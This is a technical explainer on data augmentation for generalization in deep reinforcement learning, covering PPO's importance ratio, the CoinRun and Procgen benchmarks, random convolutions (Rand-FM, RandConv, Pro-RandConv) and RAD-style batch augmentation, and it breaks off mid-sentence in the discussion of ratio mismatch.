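# Random convolutions and mixed observations as aids to generalization in deep reinforcement learning

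## Training levels, test levels and the diversity of training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, often from just an image, such as a frame of a video game or a camera's view of a robot arm. These agents can master the game levels they train on and still fail on new levels of the same game. Training on more levels would address this directly, but new levels can be difficult or impossible to get, so researchers have looked for ways to alter the images they already have. Two of the easiest methods, neither of which requires knowledge of the game, are random convolution, which applies a filter with random weights to change an image's colours and textures, and mixing observations, which blends one image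 with another.

### Policies, returns and the PPO objective

At each time step the agent receives an observation (here always an image), takes an action and collects a reward. Its policy, written π(a|o), gives the probability of each action a for an observation o. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

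$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function V(o) predicts the policy's return from observation o onward. The advantage of an action is its return minus that prediction, so a positive advantage means the action turned out better than the policy's usual behavior. The simplest estimate of the advantage uses a single step, r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t), but in practice algorithms combine such estimates over many steps.

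Most of the experiments on random convolutions and mixed observations use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between two phases. First the current policy plays and stores what happened; then the network takes many gradient steps on that stored batch. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, made three passes over each batch in eight pieces, which comes to 24 updates. After the first of these the network has already moved away from the policy that collected the data. PPO corrects for the mismatch with the importance ratio:

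$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.25 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.30, the ratio is 1.2, and the stored sample counts for a fifth more than it did at first. PPO then maximizes the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

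where A_t is the estimated advantage and ε is usually 0.2. For a good action the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, and for a bad one it stops growing once the ratio drops below 0.8. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided: if the probability of a bad action has gone up by half, the penalty applies in full. All this removes the incentive for a large change without forbidding one, since, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, the clip does not bound the ratio itself. It matters a great deal in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The full objective also subtracts the squared error of the value function and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough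 to explore.

The ratio starts at exactly 1 only if both policies receive the same image. A method that alters observations can give them different images without anyone noticing.

### CoinRun and Procgen

A level is one instance of a game, and a random seed determines its layout and appearance. A level's theme is its artwork, which does not affect how the game works. Cobbe and colleagues built the game CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have never encountered. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with saws, pacing enemies and chasms in between. The level ends after any collision or after 1,000 time steps, and only the coin gives reward. The agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image centred on its character.

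"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" describes an experiment in which agents were trained on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, and the experiment was repeated five times. The agents were then tested zero-shot, meaning that they played new levels with no further training. The larger of the two networks tested, a convolutional design known as IMPALA, did much better than the three-layer network used in earlier work on Atari games.

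| Training levels | IMPALA, training levels (% solved) | IMPALA, new levels (% solved) | Three-layer network, new levels (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 75.6 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 84.0 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

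The generalization gap is the score on the training levels minus the score on new ones. With 500 training levels and the larger network, the gap is about 19 points, even though a person would understand the game after one or two levels.

CoinRun later became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The other games include mazes, shooters and platformers, and in each a generator controls the layout, the artwork, and the placement and timing of objects. Agents usually train under one of two protocols. The hard protocol uses 500 training levels and 200 million time steps, which took about 24 GPU-hours per game in 2019. The easy protocol uses 200 simpler levels and 25 million steps, which took about three GPU-hours. Both draw test levels from the generator's full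 range. To average over games, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return as (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), where R_min is the score of an agent trained with its observations masked out and R_max is roughly the best attainable score. Some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

A small gap between training and test scores is not an achievement in itself, since a policy that acts at random has a gap of zero. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this point in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and recommend the test score as the main measure, with the gap reported beside it. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, also measured what random actions score on the same levels. After eight million steps of PPO on 200 levels of Heist, a game of keys and locks, trained agents scored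 2.88 on new levels, while random play scored 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to nearly twice the random score but left the score on new levels unchanged, so the gap widened entirely because the agents improved on the training levels.

How an agent picks its actions at test time also affects its score. In Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from the policy and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action; random play scored 1.17. Keshari checked the released code of twelve Procgen projects, including mixreg (which blends observations from different levels) and RAD (which applies standard image transformations). All eleven that test on new levels sample the actions of their PPO-style agents, so their scores are comparable in this respect.

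### Ways in which test levels differ

Papers often use "unseen levels" to mean two different things. In the Procgen protocols, one generator produces both the training and test levels from the same set of artwork. CoinRun, for example, has 34 backgrounds. If the generator picks each with equal probability, a background will appear about 15 times on average in 500 training levels, and even with 200 levels the chance that a particular background never appears is about one in 400. A test level in these protocols therefore has a new layout and a new combination of familiar images, but hardly ever a new image. Other Procgen games have larger or smaller sets of artwork, so the numbers vary, but the design is the same.

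*Network Randomization* (Lee et al., 2019) used the other design. It divided CoinRun's themes in half, trained agents on 500 levels that used only the first half, and tested them on 1,000 levels that used only the second. Agents trained on dirt, grass and planet floors were tested on sand, snow and stone. The background split was harsher than a random one would have been, because the training half included deserts and grasslands while most of the withheld half were pictures of space. An agent can do well on the first kind of test and badly on this one, because its training only required it to cope with 17 particular backgrounds, not to learn that the background is irrelevant in general.

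Besides artwork, levels can differ in layout, as when a maze has new walls, and in dynamics, the way the world responds to an action. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent trained with friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1 and tested at 0.2. Of the 55 environments they catalogued, 42 vary the starting state (which includes layout), 29 the rendering, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. A Procgen seed changes both layout and artwork, and the experimenter cannot set one while holding the other fixed. When an agent fails on a new Procgen level, the experimenter cannot tell from the score alone whether the new layout or the new artwork caused the failure. Kirk and colleagues count this as a serious weakness of benchmarks controlled only by seeds, and it makes the results of image perturbations on Procgen hard to interpret.

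### Counting diversity in levels

The CoinRun table can be used to convert a test score into a number of training levels. Suppose an agent with the larger network trains on 500 levels, with its images perturbed in some way, and solves 91% of new levels. Without the perturbation, it would have needed about 2,000 levels to do as well. Its training data then have an effective diversity of 2,000 levels, which is the number of real training levels that would give the same test score. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same kind of comparison. It plots test scores against the number of training levels and reports that mixreg reaches a given score with fewer levels.

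Effective diversity is meaningful only if everything except the data stays the same, because a better network can raise the score as much as extra levels do. In the table, the larger network with 500 levels outscores the smaller one with 4,000. The measure is also imprecise where the curve flattens. Beyond 8,000 levels, the differences for the larger network are no bigger than the spread between repeated runs. A harmful perturbation can push effective diversity below the number of levels used. On withheld themes, effective diversity may be undefined. If every extra training level uses the old artwork, the score may level off below the perturbed agent's, and no number of real levels would match it. It would be fairer there to count training themes instead of levels.

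### Randomizing the simulator, or only the picture

Training on artificial variety to make a network robust predates both benchmarks. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on crude simulated images so that it would work on real camera images. For every training image they randomized the objects' positions, the textures of the objects, table, floor and robot, the camera's position and the lighting, and they added up to ten irrelevant objects. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checker patterns, with no attempt at realism. They argued that, with enough variety, the real world would appear to the network as "just another variation". The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot that relied on it picked up its target in 38 of 40 trials. With 10,000 training images, however,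 accuracy fell markedly when there were fewer than 1,000 different textures.

Lee and colleagues describe Tobin and colleagues' work on domain randomization as an experiment on reinforcement learning agents. But Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on images labelled with the object's correct position, and used standard planning software to move the robot arm. Varying the visuals in training can also help agents. In a maze task that Lee and colleagues ran in DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment, plain PPO scored 55 points on new wall and floor styles after training with one style, and 218 after training with 16 combinations of styles. However, domain randomization needs a simulator whose textures and lights the experimenter can change, and such a simulator is often unavailable.

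In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) applied cutout, which needs only the image, to an image classifier. They blanked out one square at a random place in each training picture so that the network could not rely on a single feature. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this cut the error of one common network from 4.7% to 4.0%. The size of the blanked-out region mattered more than its shape. Accuracy rose with the size up to a point and then fell, eventually below that of a network trained without cutout.

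For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues replaced the blank square with several rectangles of varying size, each in a random colour, and noted that this closely resembled domain randomization. With 500 training levels, it raised the score on new levels. Adding two other standard regularizers helped only slightly more, so they suspected that all three addressed similar causes of overfitting. The resemblance to domain randomization is limited, because a coloured box hides part of a level and leaves the rest of its artwork unchanged. Agents trained with this form of cutout solved 39.8% of the levels in Lee and colleagues' withheld themes. In the original CoinRun experiments, plain PPO, also with 500 training levels, had solved 80% of new levels with familiar artwork. The two figures come from different experiments, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

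### What a perturbation must do

A perturbed image is sound training data only if the right action for it is the same as before, or if the training target changes to suit. *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021) states the strict form of the first alternative. A transformation f with random parameters ν must satisfy

$$V(o) = V(f(o,\nu)) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(a \mid o) = \pi(a \mid f(o,\nu))$$

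for every observation and every ν. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this property optimality invariance. A change of colours has it in CoinRun, where a saw kills whatever its colour. It would lack it in a game whose good and bad objects share a shape and differ only in colour, an extreme case in which Lee and colleagues concede that their own method would fail. A mirror image of CoinRun lacks it too, because the coin is now on the left, but the image becomes usable again if the training target swaps "left" and "right". Blending two levels raises the same difficulty in a worse form, since a picture that is half one level and half another may have no single right action.

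The perturbation must also produce the kind of variation found in the test. Kirk and colleagues find augmentation especially effective when the experimenter knows how the test will differ and can imitate the difference, but they add that simple transformations often cannot capture stronger kinds of variation. Recolouring, for example, cannot change friction or move a wall. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* goes further and claims that transformations which satisfy the invariance condition cannot add enough diversity to improve generalization. This seems too broad for a test in which only the artwork changes, because harmless colour changes supply the variety that the training levels lack. The claim is more plausible for new levels from the same generator, because an agent trained on 500 levels has already seen nearly every background it will meet,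 and mostly the layout is unfamiliar.

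## What a random convolution does to an image

A random convolution gives a finished image new colours and textures, so it needs neither the game's artwork nor a simulator. Lee and colleagues placed one in front of an agent's network in 2019, and researchers in image classification soon adopted nearly the same operation. One can work out much of what it can and cannot change with simple algebra, without training an agent or classifier.

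### From patches to pixels

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one in each of its channels: red, green and blue. A convolutional layer computes every output pixel from a small square of input pixels (the patch) and uses the same weights, its kernel, at every position. With a 3 × 3 kernel the patch has nine pixels, so 27 numbers go in and three come out. If x(p) is the colour at position p, the output is

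$$y(p) = \sum_{\delta} W_\delta \, x(p+\delta)$$

where δ runs over the nine positions in the patch and each W_δ is a 3 × 3 matrix. Nine matrices with nine entries each make 81 weights. In an ordinary network, training adjusts these weights. Here a random number generator supplies them, and training leaves them alone.

This exact layer appears in *data_augs.py*, part of the released code for DrAC, a method that uses altered images only in additional loss terms. The layer has no bias, the constant that ordinary layers add to each output. The code pads the image with zeros so that the output is the same size as the input. It draws a new kernel for every image in the batch, whereas Lee and colleagues drew one for each training iteration.

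The effect is easiest to see with a 1 × 1 kernel, where the patch is a single pixel and the weights form one matrix. Suppose the random draw gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.3 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & -0.5 \\ -0.6 & 0.5 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

A pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), becomes the first column, (0.9, 0.2, −0.6). A pure green pixel becomes the second column, (−0.3, 0.8, 0.5). A black pixel, (0, 0, 0), stays black. The network can take negative values as input, but a screen can't display them, so Lee and colleagues rescaled each channel to print examples.

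Every red pixel in the image gets the same new value, so a red key still matches a red door. That value is arbitrary and changes with each draw, so absolute colour is no longer a dependable cue. Without a bias, however, black stays black under every draw, and very dark colours stay close to black, because halving a pixel's brightness halves its output. If the program first subtracts the average colour from its images, as many image classifiers do, the average colour stays fixed instead and black changes.

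Two colours that were easy to tell apart can also end up close together. In the original image, red and green are 1.41 apart (straight-line distance in three dimensions). The matrix above puts them 1.73 apart. A different draw might have (0.5, −0.4, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.3, 0.2) as its first two columns, which would put red and green only 0.17 apart.

With a 3 × 3 kernel, the same statements hold for patches instead of pixels. Equal patches give equal outputs, so a plain wall stays plain, except for a line one pixel wide along the edge of the image, where the patches include some of the added zeros. A pixel's new colour also depends on its neighbours, so the convolution alters texture as well as colour. Fine stripes may come out stronger, fainter or in two new colours, depending on the weights drawn. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*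 (2025) describes random convolution as a change of colour, which is exact for a 1 × 1 kernel but omits the 3 × 3 kernel's effect on texture.

### The scale of the weights

Weights that are too large would swamp the network with extreme values, and weights that are too small would leave it an almost blank image. Lee and colleagues draw theirs from the Xavier normal distribution, a standard choice for setting up a network before training, and say that it keeps the variance of the image the same. They give its standard deviation as

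$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}}$$

and define the two n's as the numbers of input and output channels. Both are 3, so each weight has a variance of 2/6, or 1/3. Each output number is a sum of 27 products. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the output has a variance of 27 × 1/3 = 9. Read literally, then, the formula does not preserve the variance at all. The usual Xavier rule counts connections, so each n is the number of channels times the number of kernel positions, 3 × 9 = 27. The variance of a weight is then 2/54, or 1/27, and the output variance is exactly 1.

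The released code follows the usual rule. *data_augs.py*, adapted from RAD's Procgen code, calls PyTorch's Xavier function, which counts kernel positions. Chen, a blogger who compared Lee and colleagues' paper with their official code, found that the code uses the "Glorot normal" initializer, another name for the same distribution. Standard software libraries also count kernel positions for this initializer. The error is therefore probably only in the paper's definition of the symbols, but anyone who programmed the layer from the printed formula would get images with three times the intended contrast.

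Even with the right scale, the variance stays the same only on average over many draws. Neighbouring pixels in a real image tend to be alike, so in a smooth grey area the 27 inputs are nearly equal. Each output channel then multiplies the grey level by the sum of its 27 weights, which follows a standard normal distribution. This factor lies between −0.1 and 0.1 in about one draw in 12, nearly blanking the channel, and its absolute value exceeds 2 in about one draw in 22. It is negative half the time, which swaps light and dark. Random convolutions therefore change contrast and polarity as well as colour.

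Lee and colleagues leave some images unchanged because they found that training only on randomized images could make learning harder. With probability α, they use the identity kernel, which returns the original image. According to Chen, the official code gets the same effect by skipping the random convolution layer.

### Why shapes survive

The best-known version of the operation for image classifiers is RandConv, by Xu and colleagues. *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (Choi, Das and colleagues, 2023) builds on it and describes it in detail. The argument for RandConv is that a random convolution distorts local texture but roughly preserves the shapes of objects. Each random convolution would then produce the same scene in a new style, and a classifier trained on many styles would have to rely on shape.

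Why should shapes survive random weights? The layer is a random projection, a linear map with random entries that takes a long list of numbers to a shorter one, and such maps tend to keep different inputs apart. Take two patches, each a list of 27 numbers, at a distance d from each other. If the weights are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², each output channel differs between the two patches by a normally distributed amount with variance σ²d². Over three channels the squared distance between the outputs is

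$$\|y_1 - y_2\|^2 = \sigma^2 d^2 \, \chi^2_3$$

where χ²₃ is the sum of the squares of three independent standard normal variables. Its average is 3. The probability that the outputs lie less than half their typical (root-mean-square) distance apart is about 14%, and the probability that they lie less than a tenth of it apart is about one in 700. A layer with a single output channel would be much worse, with an 8% chance of shrinking the difference to less than a tenth.

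An edge is a place where neighbouring patches differ strongly, so most edges remain visible after a random convolution, whatever colours appear on either side. This argument doesn't cover every edge, because the same kernel is applied to all pairs of patches and any one draw may well weaken some contrast. If that contrast is between a grey saw and a grey wall, the draw hides the saw. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections can approximately preserve all distances in a set of points at once, but it needs far more than three output numbers.

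Kernel size sets a lower limit on the size of shapes that survive. A single white pixel on a black background becomes a k × k block of random colours, where k is the width of the kernel, because each output pixel whose patch contains the white one gets a colour that depends on where in the patch it falls. The pattern in the block comes from the kernel, and the white pixel determines only the block's position. If a 7 × 7 kernel is applied to a plain square 20 pixels wide, the patches centred at least three pixels inside the square's edge lie wholly within it. This leaves a 14 × 14 interior in one new colour, surrounded by a band of mixed values. A square of width w keeps a uniform interior of width w − k + 1. Anything narrower than the kernel has no such interior and blends into its surroundings.

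RandConv varies this limit by picking the kernel size k from 1, 3, 5 and 7 with equal probability for each batch. It draws weights with variance 1/(3k²), which for k = 3 is the same 1/27 as before. A 1 × 1 kernel recolours the image but keeps fine detail, while a 7 × 7 kernel scrambles everything smaller than seven pixels. In a 64 × 64 frame from CoinRun, seven pixels are about a ninth of the width, enough to cover a good part of a small enemy.

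In another variant of RandConv, the network receives a weighted average of the original image and its convolved version. Returning the image unchanged is itself a convolution, so the blend is also a convolution, with extra weight on each pixel's own colour. The blend keeps a trace of the original appearance, and black stays black. In Lee and colleagues' use of α, by contrast, each image is either wholly original or wholly randomized.

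### Large kernels and repeated small ones

Choi and colleagues argue that large kernels do more harm than good. As the kernel grows, it more easily adds artificial patterns that obscure the object, until the image no longer matches its label. On digit images 32 pixels wide, accuracy on new kinds of digits fell steeply as the kernel grew. On photographs and drawings 224 pixels wide, it fell less steeply, as one would expect if the damage depends on the size of the kernel relative to the object. They also argue that a single convolution cannot produce enough variety.

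Their remedy is to apply one 3 × 3 kernel repeatedly, with the number of passes picked at random between one and ten. Ten passes let pixels up to ten positions away affect the result, as with a 21 × 21 kernel, but the distant ones have little effect. Each pass carries a pixel's influence at most one position, so only one route leads from a corner of that 21 × 21 area to its centre, while many routes lead there from nearby pixels. Choi and colleagues tested this explanation indirectly by tapering the weights of RandConv's single large kernel toward its edges. Accuracy then fell less as the kernel grew.

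Repeating a linear operation gives another linear operation, so away from the image's border the ten passes amount to one pass with a 21 × 21 kernel. Repetition also compounds any change of scale. After ten passes, a kernel that multiplies the contrast of a smooth area by 1.3 has multiplied it by almost 14, and one that multiplies it by 0.7 has left less than 3% of it. To avoid this kind of saturation, Choi and colleagues rescale the image after each convolution. They subtract each channel's mean, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by a random factor and add a random constant, so black no longer stays black. A hyperbolic tangent then squeezes the values into the range from −1 to 1.

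Choi and colleagues also make the convolution deformable, so the kernel samples the image at slightly shifted points instead of on a regular grid. The shifts are random and vary from place to place, so outlines bend a little and identical patches no longer give exactly the same output. All the random settings stay fixed during the repeated passes on a batch. They call the complete method Pro-RandConv.

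### Evidence from image classifiers

Lee and colleagues first tested their random convolution on photographs of dogs and cats. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, from scratch on 10,047 images of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on 5,738 images of dark dogs and bright cats. Without the random convolution, it scored 95.0% on the training images and 40.3% on the test images, which is worse than guessing, so it had evidently learned to judge by colour or brightness. Adding the random convolution raised the test score to 84.4%.

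Converting the images to grey raised the score to 70.9%, while cutout (41.2%) and random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation (43.5%) hardly helped. Greyscale achieved more than two thirds of the improvement from random convolution, so Lee and colleagues understate its effect when they conclude that the simpler methods are not effective. Its success is a little puzzling, because a grey image still shows whether an animal is bright or dark. Perhaps much of the misleading cue was in the tint of the fur rather than its brightness. Inverting half the images should disrupt the brightness cue directly, yet it averaged only 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 15 points over three runs.

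Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size using validation images that also had the reversed colouring. This helped every method in the comparison, but it means that even the plain classifier was tuned with some information about the test. An earlier method reached 90.3%, but it used brightness labels and a network already trained on other photographs, neither of which the random convolution needed.

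For a broader test, Choi and colleagues trained LeNet, a small classifier, on 10,000 images from MNIST, which contains white handwritten digits on black. They then tested it on four other digit collections. They reran RandConv themselves.

| Training method | House numbers (% correct) | MNIST-style digits on photographs (% correct) | Computer-generated digits (% correct) | Postal digits (% correct) | Average (%) |
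|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 32.5 | 54.9 | 42.3 | 78.2 | 52.0 |
| RandConv | 61.7 | 84.5 | 67.9 | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Repeated 3 × 3, new weights each pass | 60.7 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 88.2 | 74.7 |
| Repeated 3 × 3, same weights | 65.7 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 94.0 | 78.3 |
| Pro-RandConv | 69.7 | 82.3 | 79.8 | 93.7 | 81.4 |

RandConv accounts for most of the gain over no augmentation. Stacking layers with different weights does not raise the average, so the improvement from repetition comes from reusing the same kernel. Choi and colleagues suggest that different weights transform the image in too many ways at once, whereas repeating one kernel distorts it gradually and consistently.

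RandConv beats every version of the repeated kernel on digits on photographs, contrary to the general trend. Those digits have MNIST's handwritten shapes with new colours and textures. The result fits the algebra, because a single random convolution is well suited to that kind of change. Pro-RandConv beats RandConv on the other three collections, where, as Choi and colleagues note, the shapes of the digits also differ. The repeated kernel with the same weights also beats RandConv on those three, and it scores slightly higher than Pro-RandConv on postal digits, so the bent outlines can explain only part of Pro-RandConv's advantage. A new CoinRun theme mostly changes colours and textures, although its sprites can have new outlines.

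These methods also take little compute. Without augmentation, one training step on 64 digit images took 3.3 milliseconds. RandConv raised this to 4.7 milliseconds and scored 73.7%. Its full version, which adds a loss that penalizes the classifier for giving different predictions for different versions of the same image, took 13 milliseconds and scored about one percentage point higher. PDEN, which trains a separate network to generate new styles, took 31.8 milliseconds and scored 73.9%.

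The benefit is smaller on ordinary pictures. PACS is a set of images of seven kinds of object in four styles: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. When Choi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one style and tested it on the other three, accuracy averaged 63.2% without augmentation, 67.5% with RandConv and 68.9% with Pro-RandConv. When they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, RandConv raised accuracy on sketches from 68.4% to 77.9% but lowered it on art, cartoons and photographs by about one to two points each. The pattern was the same with a larger network, ResNet-50.

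The likely reason is that three training styles already cover most of the variety in colour and texture that art, cartoons or photographs require, so random textures add little and make the training images harder to recognize. Sketches differ more from the other styles, and the extra variety helps with them. Pro-RandConv avoided the losses with both networks, though with ResNet-18 it gained slightly less on sketches. A random convolution may likewise add little in a game whose training levels already have many themes.

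### Colours that can only change together

Random convolutions later became common in medical imaging, where a program trained on one kind of scan often fails on another. Thaler, Urschler and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization*, identify a limit that follows from treating the whole image with one kernel. In their example of a magnetic resonance image of the heart, the left and right ventricles look alike and the muscle around them looks different. In a CT scan, the right ventricle resembles the muscle and the left ventricle stands out. No recolouring of the magnetic resonance image can produce the CT pattern, because two regions of the same intensity must get the same new intensity. (With a kernel larger than 1 × 1, a difference in texture could still separate them, since the rule then applies to equal patches.)

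Thaler and colleagues solve this by giving each labelled part of the body its own small random network. At first this exaggerated the contrast at the borders between regions, and the model they were training learned to detect that contrast, so they blend the regions smoothly where they meet. Their method outperformed RandConv and several of its successors in most comparisons on abdominal, heart and prostate scans. It also adjusts the intensities of the test images to resemble the training scans, so the separate random networks account for only part of the improvement.

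Games have the same problem, since a new theme can change the background but not the saws, or make an enemy blend into a wall it used to stand out from. A random convolution applies one rule to the whole image, so it cannot reproduce every such combination. Thaler and colleagues could treat regions separately because their training images come with a label for every pixel, but an agent playing CoinRun receives only the image.

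## Training an agent through a random convolution

Unlike a classifier, an agent acts on the images it learns from, and its actions affect which images it receives next. Training can therefore apply a random convolution to the agent's images while it plays, while it learns, or both. With PPO, this choice can determine whether training works, because the importance ratio compares the probabilities that two policies assign to the same action, and both probabilities should be computed from the same image.

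### One iteration of Rand-FM

Lee and colleagues use the convolution for both playing and learning. Their method, which later papers call Rand-FM, places a 3 × 3 random convolution f with kernel φ in front of the policy network. On CoinRun, one iteration of training runs as follows:

1. Draw one kernel φ. With probability 0.1 it is the identity kernel.
2. Play 32 copies of the game for 256 steps each. The network receives f(o; φ) in place of the observation o, so the agent acts on the altered image.
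3. Estimate the advantages from the 8,192 stored steps.
4. Make PPO's usual 24 updates on those steps, still through the same kernel.

The agent trains with a new kernel in each iteration, so a run of 100 million steps uses about 12,200 kernels. Roughly a tenth of them are the identity.

The updates minimize a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + 0.002\, L_{\text{FM}}, \qquad L_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| h(f(o;\phi)) - h(o) \big\|^2$$

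The policy loss is PPO's, computed on the altered images. In the feature matching loss, h(o) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarizes the image. The network processes both the altered and clean versions of each observation, and the loss grows with the distance between the two summaries. Without this loss, the network could learn to play well under each kernel while relying on different features for different colours. Producing identical features for every image would reduce the feature matching loss to zero, and only the policy loss prevents this, which is a good reason to give the feature matching loss a small weight. When the kernel is the identity, the two images are the same, so the feature matching loss is zero.

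Because the agent plays and learns through one kernel, the importance ratio is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid f(o_t;\phi))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid f(o_t;\phi))}$$

and it starts at exactly 1, as PPO assumes. The price is that the agent must play under whatever kernel comes up. If a draw makes the saws blend into the walls, the agent will run into them for a whole iteration, and all 8,192 steps will come from poor play.

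### Ten kernels at test time

After training, the agent still needs some rule for which image to use. Lee and colleagues draw ten kernels from the training distribution, pass the observation through each, and average the resulting action probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid o) \approx \frac{1}{10} \sum_{m=1}^{10} \pi\big(a \mid f(o;\phi_m)\big)$$

On average, one of the ten kernels is the identity, but in about 35% of draws none is. Each action now takes ten passes through the network. In tests with different numbers of kernels, each evaluated 50 times, the success rate on unseen CoinRun backgrounds rose and varied less as the number of kernels increased to about ten. Using more than that made little difference.

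Averaging action probabilities over ten kernels can improve play only if the agent keeps its kernels for longer than one step, or takes the most probable action instead of sampling. If it draws new kernels at every step and samples from the averaged probabilities, the overall chance of each action is the same with one kernel as with ten, because the average of ten random draws has the same expected value as a single draw. The two agents would then play equally well, with the same spread between evaluations. Keeping a single kernel for a whole episode would be riskier than keeping ten, because a kernel that hides the saws would spoil the entire episode if used alone, but the other nine could outweigh it in an average.

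### What each part contributes

To measure the effect of the feature matching loss, Lee and colleagues trained agents on one CoinRun level with a single background, then tested them on the same level with different backgrounds. Agents trained with plain PPO solved 34.6% of the test episodes, compared with 76.7% for those trained with the random convolution alone and 78.1% for those trained with the convolution and feature matching. The standard deviations over three runs were 1.3 points for the convolution alone and 3.5 with feature matching, so the 1.4-point difference between the two could be due to chance.

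They also measured the features directly. For a frame from one recorded episode, they found the frame with the closest features in an episode with another background, then found the closest match to that second frame in the first episode. They counted the original frame as consistent if this match was within one frame of it. Feature matching raised the share of consistent frames from 64.7% to 67.8%, again less than the spread between runs, while the share for plain PPO was 18.9%. Nearly all of Rand-FM's benefit in this experiment therefore comes from the convolution.

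They varied the other parts on the larger CoinRun task, the one with withheld themes. Of the clean fractions they tried, where 1 is plain PPO, 0.1 gave the best score on the withheld themes.

To test where the random layer works best, Lee and colleagues left out the feature matching loss and moved the layer from the input to deeper points in the network. The deeper the layer was, the worse the agents did on the withheld themes. A random layer in the residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers, did improve generalization, but not as much as one at the input. They conclude that randomizing only the local features of the image can be enough. A likely reason deeper placement works less well is that the channels have different meanings at different depths. At the input they are red, green and blue, and an agent can play well with these scrambled. Further in,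 one channel may respond to saws and another to floors, and a random mixture of the two leaves the next layer with no stable signal for either.

Lee and colleagues chose the clean fraction and the number of test kernels by how well the agent scored on unseen artwork. For dropout and the other regularizers in the comparison, they used the settings Cobbe and colleagues had recommended. This gives Rand-FM a small advantage, though probably not enough to explain gains as large as those on the changed backgrounds.

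### Altering only the learning batch

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) designed RAD, a module meant to work with any learning algorithm. The agent plays on the original images, and the program alters the images in the batch just before each update. The learning algorithm does not change. They tested ten transformations, including random convolution. With PPO, different parts of the batch get different transformations, but each transformation stays fixed over time, so an enemy keeps its colour from one frame to the next.

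RAD never makes the agent play on a distorted image. It worked well with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from old stored experience without an importance ratio: on simulated robot tasks, random crops and shifts roughly quadrupled its scores. PPO does use the ratio, and if the program stores the old probabilities from play and alters the images afterwards, the ratio becomes

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid f(o_t))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

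with an altered image above the line and an original one below it. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this ratio need not start at 1 and that some transformations can make it arbitrarily large. *ESP*, a 2023 paper on PPO with several agents, repeats the warning for transformations that change actions as well as observations.

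Suppose the probability of jumping is 0.5 under the old policy on the original image and 0.1 under the current policy on the convolved one. The ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 before any update has changed the network, so PPO treats the effect of the convolution as a large change in the policy. With a clip range of 0.2, clipping replaces 0.2 by 0.8. If the jump's advantage is −1, PPO takes the smaller of −0.2 and −0.8, which is the constant −0.8. Its gradient is zero, so the sample contributes nothing to the policy update.

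A discarded sample is not the worst case. When the clip does not apply, the gradient is proportional to the ratio, so the same mismatch can also shrink or magnify an update:

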